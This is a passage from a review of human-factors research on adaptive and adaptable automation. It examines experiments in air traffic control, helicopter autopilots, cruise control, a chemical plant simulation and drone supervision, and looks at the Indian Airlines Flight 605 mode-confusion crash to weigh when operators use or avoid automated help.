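One possible reason is that an aid that comes and goes without warning seems much like an unreliable one to the operator. Kaber and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, in which people coped better with unreliable automation when it provided information than when it recommended decisions. But they also describe a 1997 experiment in which Hilburn and colleagues gave experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts and advised on how to resolve them. The controllers' mental workload rose least when the tool came on only in heavy traffic, rather than always or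 never. Adaptive automation can therefore benefit decision making, at least when the users are experienced and traffic triggers the automation.

### Helping where the operator is short of capacity

The stage that is automated may matter less than whether the aid relieves whatever limits the operator's performance. In a simulation of a military ground robot, 60 students had to drive the robot along a route, look for armed people on its camera and report changes on a map. The camera and map tasks competed for visual attention, while driving was fairly easy. A sound signalled each map change for 31 students, and the robot drove itself for the other 29.

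The sound raised the share of map changes that students identified from 44% to 64%. Automatic driving raised it only to 48%, although driving belongs to action implementation, the stage that had seemed to gain most in the first air traffic experiment. Automating the second click may have worked in that experiment because issuing clearances took up a lot of the students' time. Although the sound helped more with the map, students who had it reported more effort and time pressure than those with automatic driving.

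Each student had the aid continuously in two runs and intermittently in two others. The intermittent runs were meant to represent adaptive automation, with the aid following changes in task demand. Students identified fewer map changes in these runs than in the continuous ones (50% compared with 60% among students with the sound) but detected slightly more threats. Heart-rate measurements suggested that intermittent help lowered workload for students with the sound and raised it for students with automatic driving. The experimenters concluded that adapting to demand helps when the aid suits the demand.

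The experiment's schedule doesn't support that conclusion. Demand usually changed every six minutes, and the aid switched on or off three minutes later, to imitate the time a system needs to detect a change. The aid was therefore on for exactly half of the busy time and half of the quiet time. A timer that ignored demand could have produced the same overlap between aid and demand. The experiment is good evidence that the kind of aid matters, but it can't show whether well-timed shifts help.

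### Routine work and recovery after failure

As the degree of automation rises, routine performance usually improves and workload falls, but operators lose situation awareness and get worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of the effect by Onnasch and colleagues. Their "degree of automation" combines level and stage, so it is higher when the machine does more of the work and when it automates later stages.

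Griffiths and colleagues tested recovery with 204 students in an air traffic simulation. For half of them, the machine highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would conflict. For the other half, the machine resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30.

Students whose machine normally resolved the conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, but they were not significantly less likely to deal with them. Their workload was only slightly lower (p = .08). The experiment therefore supports part of the trade-off, mainly the slower recovery.

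Griffiths and colleagues also asked students to rate their workload every three minutes on a ten-point scale. For each point a rating rose above the student's own average, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. This is a problem for adaptive systems that add automation when workload is high, because operators are then least likely to notice its mistakes. The added automation might lower workload enough to compensate, but this experiment couldn't test that because it kept the degree of automation fixed. The team's 2022 experiment had found no effect of workload on recovery, so workload ratings are an uncertain basis for triggering a shift.

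### Can operators avoid the trade-off by choosing?

Adaptable automation might avoid the trade-off if operators handed over enough to benefit from the machine but stayed involved enough to catch its failures. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues tested this at Idaho National Laboratory in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015). In their first experiment, with 101 students, they found no difference between adaptable automation and a fixed intermediate level. But the students had only an hour, and many lost control of the process and never regained it.

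In the second experiment, 16 laboratory employees trained for a day and then worked four more sessions. They ran a simulated plant that mixed a fictional chemical for two customers, keeping seven temperatures, tank levels and concentrations within range. In each session, they spent 20 minutes in each of four modes. They did everything themselves in manual mode and supervised the machine in automatic mode. The intermediate mode was a consent design, based on a scale from Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). When a value drifted, the machine proposed a correction and waited for the operator to confirm it. In the adaptable mode, operators could hand over any of four sections of the plant, as long as the sections before it were also automatic.

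Customers sometimes changed their orders, and pumps sometimes failed. The table shows how many seconds, on average, at least one value was out of range during a one-minute period:

| Mode | Before an order change | During the change | After the change | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
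| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The performance ranking of the modes reverses completely after a fault. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that adaptable automation would beat the intermediate mode in both routine work and recovery. It did better in routine work, but operators recovered from faults more slowly with it, probably because they had handed over much of the plant and a high degree of automation usually slows recovery. Operators could limit that risk by choosing to automate less, but they could not eliminate it.

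Part of the delay came from the controls, because if a failed pump was on automatic, the operator had to switch it to manual before correcting the flow. The results are also averages without significance tests, and participants' average time out of range after a fault varied from 2 to 35 seconds.

Le Blanc and colleagues also concluded that more automation led to poorer situation awareness, but their freeze-probe results barely support this. Participants averaged 6.92 out of 7 when asked which values were out of range and 5.75 out of 6 when asked about recent events. The modes differed by only about a tenth of a point on either question. The test was probably too easy, since "nothing is out of range" was so often the right answer.

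### Who should switch depends on what switches

The Idaho experiment shows that an adaptable system can look good or bad depending on whether the experimenter includes failures. The same is probably true of an adaptive system that keeps the degree of automation high. The experiment had no adaptive mode, so it can't show whether an adaptive system would have chosen better than the operators did.

The stage also affects how useful each kind of switching can be. When a machine takes over tracking, it immediately frees the operator's hand and much of their attention. A workload trigger can then work as intended, and deciding when to press a key is a large burden by comparison. An analysis table, however, may add to the load that triggered it. In that case, an operator who could close the table might do better than one who had to wait for the system to remove it. The space-bar results are therefore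 weak evidence about who should control a decision aid or a table of aircraft.

Clamann directly tested whether the best arrangement depends on the stage, using 40 people and a similar air traffic task. The computer chose when to shift based on gauge performance, and either suggested the change or imposed it. Clamann expected suggestions to work better for information acquisition and action implementation, and imposed changes to work better for analysis and decision making, where considering a suggestion would interrupt people already thinking hard.

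The results did not show this pattern. During automated periods, people performed better when the machine had suggested the shift than when it had imposed it, and better with automated information acquisition than with automated decision making. The experiment found no evidence that the effect of suggesting rather than imposing a shift depended on which stage was automated. But each person experienced only one kind of automation, which left few people per stage and little chance of detecting such a difference. The computer also chose when to shift in both conditions, so the experiment compared ways of authorising a shift but did not test who should initiate it.

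## Why do operators leave automation off when they are busiest?

Clamann's computer chose when to shift control, so participants never had to judge when they needed help. Adaptable automation leaves that judgement to operators, who have the least attention to spare for it when help would be most useful. Many operators hardly use the help. Most students with the space bar, for example, had the machine track only about 7% of the time.

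Leaving an aid off can be a sensible choice when using it takes more attention than it frees. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* warns that automation may even add work when workload is already at its peak.

### The price of ten seconds of help

Suppose, for example, that a tracking task takes 40% of an operator's attention, so 10 seconds of automatic tracking frees the equivalent of 4 seconds of full attention. If deciding that help is needed and switching the automation on also takes 4 seconds of full attention, the operator gains nothing. If the automation stays on for 60 seconds instead, it frees 24 seconds and the operator gains 20.

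Deciding whether help is needed takes attention even when the answer is no. Suppose the decision accounts for 3 of those 4 seconds, and the operator makes it five times for each key press. Each period of help then takes 16 seconds of attention. The gain from the 60-second period shrinks to 8 seconds, and the ten-second period becomes a clear loss, so an operator who gets only ten seconds of help would do better to ignore the automation.

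### An autopilot that nobody used as planned

Alex Kirlik modelled this trade-off in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991), after an experiment in which people did not use an autopilot the way its designers had intended. One person flew a scout helicopter around a simulated area of 100 square miles for 30 minutes, looking for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions, which took 5 to 15 seconds at a time. While they typed, the scout coasted to a stop unless the autopilot was flying it.

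The experimenters expected people to fly by hand, engage the autopilot before typing, and take over again afterwards. None of the five people who worked alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to be on autopilot while typing than at other times.

Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds because the pilot first had to mark a destination on a map with a cursor. This could take twice as long as the typing. The autopilot also flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. Some of the typing was also urgent, because a late command in an emergency could mean losing one of the other helicopters for the rest of the mission.

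Kirlik's model describes this situation with six numbers, three for the work and three for the aid:

| Parameter | Belongs to | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between typing sessions | The work | 40 seconds |
| Average length of a typing session | The work | 10 seconds |
| Penalty for each second's delay before typing | The work | Varied |
| Time to engage the autopilot | The aid | 0.5 to 10 seconds |
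| Time to disengage it | The aid | 1 second |
| Manual flying compared with the autopilot | The aid | Varied, up to about twice as good |

One unit of performance is what the autopilot achieves in one second. A pilot who flies 40% better achieves 1.4 units a second by hand, but none while typing with the autopilot off.

At any moment, the pilot is in one of four states, flying either by hand or on autopilot, with or without something to type. A strategy picks one of the two modes for each state, so there are 16 possible strategies. Kirlik treats the problem as a Markov decision process, in which the best choice depends only on the current state. The calculation starts with any strategy and works out its average earnings. It then switches the choice in each state where the other mode would earn more, and repeats these steps until no switch would improve the strategy.

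Suppose a pilot is 40% better than the autopilot and needs 8 seconds to engage it, which was roughly the average in the experiment. If the pilot never uses the autopilot, each cycle earns 56 units during 40 seconds of flying and none during 10 seconds of typing, an average of 1.12 units a second. If the pilot switches as the designers intended, the pilot still earns 56 units while flying, then spends 8 seconds engaging the autopilot, earns 10 units while typing, and spends one second disengaging the autopilot. The total is 66 units in 59 seconds, also about 1.12 a second.

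So even if delay costs nothing, the designers' strategy is no better than ignoring the autopilot. If each second of delay costs 5 units, the pilot loses 40 units in every cycle. The same calculation gives these averages, in units per second:

| Time to engage | Penalty per second of delay | Always by hand | Always on autopilot | Autopilot only while typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
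| 8 seconds | 0 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 1 second | 5 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 8 seconds | 5 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Leaving the autopilot off is therefore the right choice when the pilot flies clearly better than it does and either engaging it is slow or the other task is urgent. With Kirlik's values, the pilot must be more than 25% better, because the scout stands still while the pilot types, which takes a fifth of the time. Pilots with a smaller advantage should usually leave the autopilot on throughout. With a penalty of 5 units, switching back and forth is the best strategy only if engaging the autopilot takes a second or less.

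However, being busy can also be a reason to automate. If typing sessions came every 10 seconds instead of every 40, a pilot flying by hand would leave the scout standing still half the time. To match the autopilot, that pilot would have to fly twice as well as it did, which was about the best anyone could do in this task. When interruptions are that frequent, it is best to engage the autopilot once and leave it on. This reasoning doesn't apply to a short, urgent interruption, because the pilot could deal with much of it in the time it takes to get help.

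The model helps explain the pilots' behaviour, but it doesn't show that they chose well. Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely, and the analysis does not compare each pilot's own flying with the autopilot's. Any of the three who used one mode almost exclusively could have picked the wrong one. The two who mixed modes seemed to fly by hand near cargo and the home base, where the map cursor was too coarse to mark the right spot. The model also counts only time, not the mental effort of noticing that help would be worthwhile. Including that effort would make switching even less attractive.

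Kirlik also cites a 1985 flight simulation by Berg and Sheridan, in which people were reluctant to use an autopilot because engaging it took more time and effort than it was worth.

### Staying put

If switching takes effort, operators should tend to settle on one setting, which need not be "off". Sauer and Chavaillaz found this tendency when they pooled five of their experiments in *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017). The 154 participants ran a simulation of a complex work environment and could choose among up to six levels of automation. About 95% used one level more than half the time. Most participants seldom switched, and when they did, they usually made a small adjustment.

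Operators mostly favoured intermediate levels of automation, though those in the Li experiment often chose the highest level, so operators don't seem to have a general preference for manual control. The space bar's ten-second timer may have made such a preference look stronger than it was, because it kept returning students to manual tracking unless they acted.

Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, provides a better test of how much the starting point matters. Seventeen students kept two water reservoirs within limits, clicked on a bar whenever it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. The computer could take over only the gauges. Every student worked under several arrangements, with the following results:

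| Who turned the gauge automation on | Who turned it off | Average screen updates with automation on |
|---|---|---|
| The student | The student | 19 |
| The system, when performance dropped | The student | 53 |
| The system, when performance dropped | The system, when performance recovered | 30 |

In the first two arrangements, students could end the automation whenever they liked by pressing the same key, but they left the gauges automated for far longer if the system had started the automation. The difference was just as large in a second experiment with 18 students, who left the gauges automated for 20 updates when they started the automation themselves and 63 when the system did. The same people on the same task therefore looked reluctant to use automation when they had to start it, but happy to rely on it once the system had. Part of the difference may have arisen because the system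 would have automated the gauges again at the next lapse, which could have made taking them back seem pointless.

The experiment also varied how much water drained from the reservoirs. The system automated the gauges more as the task became harder, but students who controlled the switching did not. Designers of adaptable automation worry about this failure to ask for more help as the workload rises.

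Under the task's scoring rules, however, they were right to leave the automation off. They earned 20 points for each gauge they reset by hand and none for those the computer reset, and Montgomery had told them that keeping the gauges could earn them more. Automating the gauges did not improve anyone's control of the reservoirs, so it would only have lost them points. Students earned the most points when they controlled the switching, averaging 1,714, compared with 1,367 under an arrangement that relied heavily on automation. They missed 14% of the gauge events, compared with 5% under that arrangement, so a designer who looked only at the gauges would conclude that they should have used the automation more. When Montgomery recalculated the scores to give credit for automatic resets, the two arrangements were almost equal (1,872 and 1,869).

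### Cruise control in traffic

Drivers in a recent simulator study used automation less when the driving became more complex. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, let 29 people turn adaptive cruise control on and off as they pleased. The system held a chosen speed and slowed down for curves and for the vehicle ahead. Each person drove the same route six times, through a small town and along a highway, taking about eight minutes per drive. Traffic varied, and on half the drives a voice asked them to add pairs of two-digit numbers.

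The table shows the share of driving time with cruise control on:

| Traffic | Without sums | With sums |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| Heavier | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Heavier, with roadworks | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The sums made no detectable difference (p = .947). The drop of about 10 percentage points from light traffic to roadworks was significant (p = .022). But drivers turned the system on about as often in all conditions, three or four times per drive.

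Drivers had good reasons to use cruise control less around roadworks. They had to lower the set speed themselves for the 70 km/h zones, and they had to press a button before they could brake, because the brake pedal did not work while the system was on. The system may also have helped less there. Drivers kept a steadier position in the lane with cruise control on, but the difference was not significant on the drives with roadworks. Even where it was significant, the difference is weak evidence of a benefit, because drivers chose when to use the system and may have chosen the easier stretches.

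The lack of an effect from distraction is harder to interpret. In questionnaires, drivers said they used cruise control to help them manage everything during the demanding tasks, but they also said it was hard to activate in complex traffic, particularly when they were distracted. These two tendencies may have cancelled each other out. Each sum was also short, like a typing session in Kirlik's task, so turning cruise control on for one would hardly have been worth the effort. Since Halin and colleagues compared totals for whole drives, a driver who turned it on just before a sum and off soon afterwards would barely have changed the result.

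The drivers also may not have needed help while doing the sums. They kept a steadier lane position when distracted and were more likely to stay strictly within the speed limit. Not using the automation under extra load is a mistake only if using it would have improved something.

### Cost, habit, confidence or misjudgement

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) divides mistaken choices about using automation into three kinds. Operators may not realise they have a choice, may misjudge what the automatic and manual options are worth, or may knowingly choose the worse one. Leaving automation off is an error only if one of these has happened. To tell whether it was an error, an experimenter has to know what the operator was trying to achieve and how well they would have done with more automation.

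Montgomery's experiment comes closest, because it had an explicit scoring rule and the same students also worked with more automation. Under that rule, their decision to keep control of the gauges was reasonable. But they also left the gauges automated once the system had taken over, even though the same rule gave them a reason to take back control. Calculating points can't explain both choices, and neither can physical effort, since switching took one key press. The remaining explanations are habit and the mental effort of reconsidering, which the experiment can't separate.

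John Lee and Neville Moray's well-known explanation is that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own manual control, and automate when trust is greater. In Kirlik's terms, the operator is estimating how manual flying compares with the autopilot. This estimate can be accurate, and Bailey and colleagues note that in Lee and Moray's work, trust and the use of automation varied with how reliable the automation was, as they should. But an overconfident pilot would fly by hand when the autopilot would do better, which would be an error of the second kind.

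Trust and self-confidence can explain which mode a person settles on, but they explain less well why people don't automate more when busy. If anything, an overloaded operator should lose confidence in manual control and automate more. General distrust doesn't fit the cruise-control results either, as 26 of the 29 drivers said they favoured driving automation features. Parasuraman and Riley, in their 1997 review of how people use automation, trace much underuse to frequent false alarms, a reliability problem that can arise at any workload.

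There is little direct evidence that operators misjudge their own load. Halin's drivers noticed that doing sums made driving harder. On a seven-point scale of how complicated it was to drive safely, they rated drives with roadworks 4.9 when they also did sums and 3.4 when they didn't. Their use of cruise control still didn't change, so a failure to notice the load probably doesn't explain why they didn't use it more. But they gave these ratings after each drive, and people may recognise overload more easily afterwards than while it is happening.

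One result even suggests that operators ask for more help when they have more to do. In the space-bar experiment, students with the less reliable gauge automation had more failures to catch, and they switched the tracking nearly twice as often. The difference was not statistically significant, because students varied so much in how they used the key. According to Bailey and colleagues, Harris, Hancock and Arthur also found few effects in a 1993 study of task load and the use of automation, and blamed the variety of strategies. Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk as influences on use, but consider individual differences too large for easy prediction.

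The best-supported reason operators ignore automation during a short burst of work is that deciding to use it and switching it on take time and effort. This explains why the expected strategy failed in the helicopter task, and it fits the space-bar experiment, in which students managed fuel better when they received the same help without having to ask for it. Over longer periods, when one press would bring minutes of help, the time and effort are too small to matter much, and habit is the more likely reason.

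### Making help worth asking for

The most direct remedy is to let each period of automation last longer. Operators would then make the effort of deciding once and have help for as long as they needed it, as drivers in the steering experiment could.

Faster switching also helps, but how much depends on the work. For the pilot in the table above, cutting the time to engage the autopilot from 8 seconds to 1 raises the best possible average from 1.12 to 1.27 when there is no penalty for delay. When the penalty is high, the best average rises only to 1.17. Designers can use the model to estimate such gains before they build anything, which is one of the uses proposed in Kirlik's 1993 article in *Human Factors*.

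Operators can also arrange help before they need it. The pilots in Kirlik's model could not do this because demands arrive at random, but drivers who pressed the steering button between bends did something similar. Planning ahead removes the penalty for delay, but the set-up still takes time. If the pilot in the table could foresee each typing session and engage the autopilot beforehand, the average would be about 1.07, still slightly below flying by hand. With typing sessions of 30 seconds, planning would be worthwhile, because the pilot would average 1.05, compared with 0.80 by hand and 1.00 on autopilot throughout.

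Very busy people tend not to plan, so operators have to plan during a quiet period or have someone else do it for them. Kirlik notes that an organisation can set the strategy for using an aid. For instance, an operating procedure could require a crew to engage the autopilot before a phase of flight that is always busy. When nobody can predict the busy period, a prompt from the system could save operators from having to check constantly.

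Practice may help most of all. Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995), in *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, used a set of tasks much like the MATB. Automatic tracking lowered reported workload, improved resource management, and made monitoring slower but more accurate. People tired just as quickly as when they tracked by hand. After seven hours of training, participants who could choose switched between manual and automatic tracking, and performed better than when they had only one or the other. This is good evidence that operators can learn to time control shifts well, because poorly timed shifts should not have beaten both alternatives.

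Montgomery's students, however, completed six sessions after training and still did not automate more when the task got harder. What people learn from practice probably depends on what the task rewards, and Montgomery's scoring rule rewarded students for handling the gauges themselves.

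## What do system-initiated changes do to the operator's awareness?

When the system initiates a control shift, the operator does not have to decide when to ask for help but may not know that control has changed. An operator who presses a key to engage an autopilot knows that it is on, but if the autopilot engages itself, the operator has to notice the change and work out what it means for their own job.

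An operator who misses the shift has lost mode awareness, which is knowing what the automation is doing and its current settings. That can lead to a mode error, an action that would have suited the previous mode but is wrong in the present one. For example, a pilot might leave the throttles alone, believing the automation is still holding the speed. Even an operator who notices the shift may spend several seconds trying to understand it, which delays other tasks.

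An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the operator did not expect or cannot explain. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, used simulator studies, surveys and incidents to explain how these surprises develop in airline cockpits. Crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the mode displays. For example, the aircraft may fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then the crew may have little time to recover.

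According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Adaptive automation meets the first condition by design, so good training and feedback matter more for it than for automation that waits for a command. Finding out what the automation is doing also takes the most effort when something goes wrong, because people then have to exchange more information with the machine, and this is when the crew has the least effort to spare.

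### An approach with the engines at idle

Indian Airlines Flight 605, an Airbus A320, crashed short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, in good weather. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-231* explains the automation involved. In one descent mode, the automatic throttle varies the thrust to hold a target speed. In another, called open descent, it leaves the engines at idle, and the speed depends on how steeply the nose points down. A pilot flying by hand in open descent has to follow the pitch commands on the display to keep the speed on target.

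The crew switched off the autopilot about seven miles from the runway but left these pitch commands on. The FAA's *Airbus Briefing Indian Airlines Flight 605* (2022) reconstructs what probably happened next. One pilot started to set a target altitude of 6,000 feet at a moment when doing so made the system revert to a climb mode, and thrust rose briefly. The pilot seems to have caught the error quickly and selected a new altitude, but it was below the airfield's elevation, which put the system into open descent with the engines at idle.

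The speed fell from the target of 132 knots to 106. An automatic protection began to add thrust at 114 knots, and the crew pushed the throttles forward at about 106, but the engines could not speed up in time. The aircraft hit a golf course about 2,800 feet short of the runway, and 92 of the 146 people on board died.

Changing the target altitude had also changed how the aircraft controlled its thrust. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change, in which the system changes its own behaviour based on its internal logic, the conditions it senses and its interpretation of a pilot's input. The pilots also got little feedback, because the A320's throttle levers stay still when the automatic throttle changes the thrust. To leave the mode by switching off the pitch commands, the pilots would have had to switch them off on both sides of the cockpit. Switching them off on one side removes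 them from that pilot's display but leaves the engines at idle.

According to the FAA briefing, however, the crew identified the new mode a short time later and left it in place, although the rules prohibited it below 1,000 feet. The FAA attributes the loss of speed to the crew's incorrect selections. They knew the name of the mode but apparently did not realize that nothing was holding their speed. An accident like this can show how a mode change does harm, but experiments are needed to find out how often and under what conditions.

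### Linked tasks at different levels

The Air Force team that studied drone supervision had participants assign new imaging targets to aircraft as the targets arrived, then reroute the aircraft. The team set each task to a low or a high level of automation, which gave two similar combinations and two mixed ones. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants completed both tasks faster when the levels were similar.

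Participants had reported fairly low workload, so the team repeated the experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Similar automation levels again gave better performance on several tasks. The team concluded that mixed levels caused mode errors, in which participants acted on a false idea of how the automation was set.

That conclusion is based on how well people performed. Ruff and Calhoun do not describe any test of whether participants knew which level was active. Alternating between a hands-on task and a mostly automatic one might take extra effort without causing confusion. The experimenters also chose the levels, so these experiments tested the combinations that a control shift can produce, not the shift itself.

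Even so, the result suggests a risk for adaptive automation. A system that automates one of two linked tasks to relieve a busy operator creates a mixed combination, and the confusion could cancel the relief. Raising both levels would avoid the mixture but leave the operator doing less of the work. It is also unclear what makes two levels "similar". A list of possible aircraft for a target and a list of possible routes may not require the same involvement.

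Changing the automation level of a single task is not always harmful, though. In the same team's first test of adaptive automation, the system changed only the level of image analysis. Participants did better on that task and on others than with a fixed level, and they preferred the adaptive version. Image analysis may have been a safer task to adjust because it was not half of a two-step job.

Dividing a single task can cause a similar problem. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, summarises US Navy experiments with a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. In some conditions, the automation handled part of the gauge-monitoring task and left the rest to the operator. This raised reported workload and left operators relatively poorly aware of how the automation was performing. Operators without help only had to spot a deviation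 and press a key, whereas those with partial help also had to work out whether they or the machine should respond.

### Workload after the switch

Operators may also take time to feel the benefit of automated help. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023), a dissertation from the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports three experiments with 40 people each, using a newer version of the same battery. Rowan built computer models that estimate workload from the tasks a person is doing, and checked them against participants' ratings and objective measures. The first experiment compared novices with experienced participants at low and high workload, and the models for the third included transitions between manual and automatic control.

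Workload stayed raised for a while after these transitions, and Rowan concluded that both workload models and system designs have to allow for this increase. A designer who assumes that workload drops as soon as automation starts will therefore overestimate the benefit of a short period of help. The increase may not be unique to adaptive automation, since operators who start a shift themselves also have to adjust to a different task. Rowan's list of unintended consequences also includes trouble working out the current mode and delays in managing workload.

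### Taking over from a distracted driver, or handing back

In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tested two systems that reacted in opposite ways to the same sign of distraction. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car along an empty road at a fixed 70 km/h. Each drive lasted almost six minutes, and six times during it a beep signalled them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel. An eye tracker detected when they looked away from the screen.

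In the backup version, drivers steered by hand, and the car took over after they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. It returned the steering once they had looked at the road for 4.5 seconds in total without another long glance away. In the forced version, the car normally steered itself, and it returned the steering to drivers who looked away for 1.5 seconds. This may seem perverse, but Cabrall and colleagues point out that some production cars also hand control back to drivers who fail to supervise the automation. Everyone drove with both versions and also entirely by hand. Apart from the shares of time and the preferences, the figures below are medians:

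| Measure | By hand | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automatic steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, during manual steering only | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| NASA-TLX workload | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| CD task score (out of 10) | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
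| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced version had the best average lane position only because the car steered itself for three quarters of the drive. When drivers had to steer, they were less accurate than with the backup version or in fully manual driving. Their largest errors were also significantly larger than with the backup version, but not clearly larger than in fully manual driving (p = .044; Cabrall and colleagues set the threshold at .005).

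Part of the difference may come from details of the design. While the automation steered, the steering wheel had no connection to the car's front wheels. When control returned, the steering jumped to whatever angle the driver was holding. The warnings also differed. With the backup version, a yellow bar appeared on the dashboard 1.4 seconds before the driver had to steer again, when the driver was already watching the road. With the forced version, it appeared 0.75 seconds before the handover, when the driver had been looking away for 0.75 seconds and was unlikely to see it.

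Drivers using the backup version knew the car would take over, and they looked away from the road more. Their better CD scores therefore came partly from paying less attention to driving. The automation never failed in this experiment, and the road had no other vehicles or obstacles, so looking away had no consequences that the automation could not handle. It could matter more in real traffic.

### Help that raised awareness

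System-initiated help can also improve awareness of the wider situation. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 people supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets the drone found, dealt with obstacles in the robot's path, responded to radio messages, and pressed the space bar when an icon moved on the map. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the mission while it continued, which tested their situation awareness.

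Only target identification could become automatic. In manual missions, it never did. In "static" missions, it became automatic halfway through for everyone. In adaptive missions, the software checked at the same halfway point how many of the first four map changes the participant had caught, and automated the task only if the figure was below 50%. A spoken and written message announced the change, and the automation then stayed on until the end. The awareness and map figures below are for the second half of the missions:

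| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes detected | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Static and adaptive automation both gave clearly better results than manual work on all three measures. Adaptive automation also gave better results than static automation on map changes and workload, but the difference on the awareness questions was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that giving help according to each person's performance had a benefit beyond that of automation itself.

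The way the trigger worked makes that conclusion doubtful. The automation came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions (four per participant), and in those 60 participants received the same help at the same point as in the static missions. When the radio task was hard, the automation came on for every participant, so the adaptive and static conditions were identical and better targeting can't explain an advantage there. Excluding the people who did not receive the help left the statistical results unchanged, which also suggests that withholding it was not the cause. The difference is about 0.6 of a map change per half-mission, and could reflect chance or some part of the procedure unrelated to the trigger.

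The comparison with manual work is more informative. The system also started the control shift in the static missions, based on time, so both conditions show that people can become more aware of the situation after a change they did not start. However, the awareness scores may exaggerate the gain. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%, so the manual score of 29.7% suggests that participants often had no time to answer. The questions were also about vehicles and enemy troops, not about which tasks the automation was doing.

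There was no condition in which participants could turn on the automation themselves, an arrangement under which Kidwell's participants had detected slightly more changes.

In the preparatory experiment, which involved another 16 people and no automation, participants caught 35.2% of map changes that occurred while they were working with the drone, but only 13.3% of those that occurred when the robot stopped and its status bar flashed. The flash drew their attention away from the map, and the stopped robot gave them something else to do. A control shift that draws attention could likewise make an operator miss other events, even if the operator notices the shift itself.

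In *Adaptive Automation*, a literature review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. Limited research also suggested that it helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures.

### What decides the outcome

Shifting control too rarely can also harm awareness, so frequent shifts are not necessarily worse than rare ones. In one experiment, a task was automatic for 40 minutes, manual for ten and automatic again for 40. During the first automatic period, people got worse at noticing the automation's failures. The manual interval restored their monitoring to its original level, but it declined again at about the same rate in the second automatic period. In the Navy programme, operators did a task by hand for ten minutes, monitored it under automation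 for the next ten, and then took it back. Morrison reports no loss of manual performance when they did.

Ten minutes is much longer than the intervals in some adaptive systems. The intervals in the EEG experiment averaged ten seconds, but the yoked controls had the same schedule, so comparing the groups could not show whether switching that often was harmful. The drone experiment with performance and time triggers is somewhat reassuring, since the group with more changes of level did not perform significantly worse.

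An understandable rule seems to reduce surprise, as it did in Miller's drone experiment, but the driving study suggests that predictability is not enough. Drivers had read how both versions worked and had practised with each for about three minutes. One version made drivers steer when they looked away, while the other had the car steer. The two rules are equally easy to learn, yet the results were very different.

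The difference was whether the shift added work when the driver was busy. The backup version also returned the steering to drivers, but only after they had been looking at the road. During manual steering, they then stayed closer to the centre of the lane than people who steered throughout, partly because the automation had just centred the car. The operators in the Navy experiments also took work back without trouble, on a schedule that did not target moments when they were distracted. Handing work to people can keep them involved, but a system that does so because they are not paying attention gives them the work when they are least ready for it.

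Even a shift in the right direction depends on detecting the right moment. Some distracted drivers glanced between the CD player and the road so quickly that they never looked away for 1.5 seconds at a stretch, so the backup did not come on. At other times, the eye tracker may have lost track of a driver's eyes and triggered an unnecessary shift. In the reconnaissance missions, the 50% threshold was so easy to fall short of that it hardly distinguished people who needed help from people who didn't.

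### When control starts to oscillate

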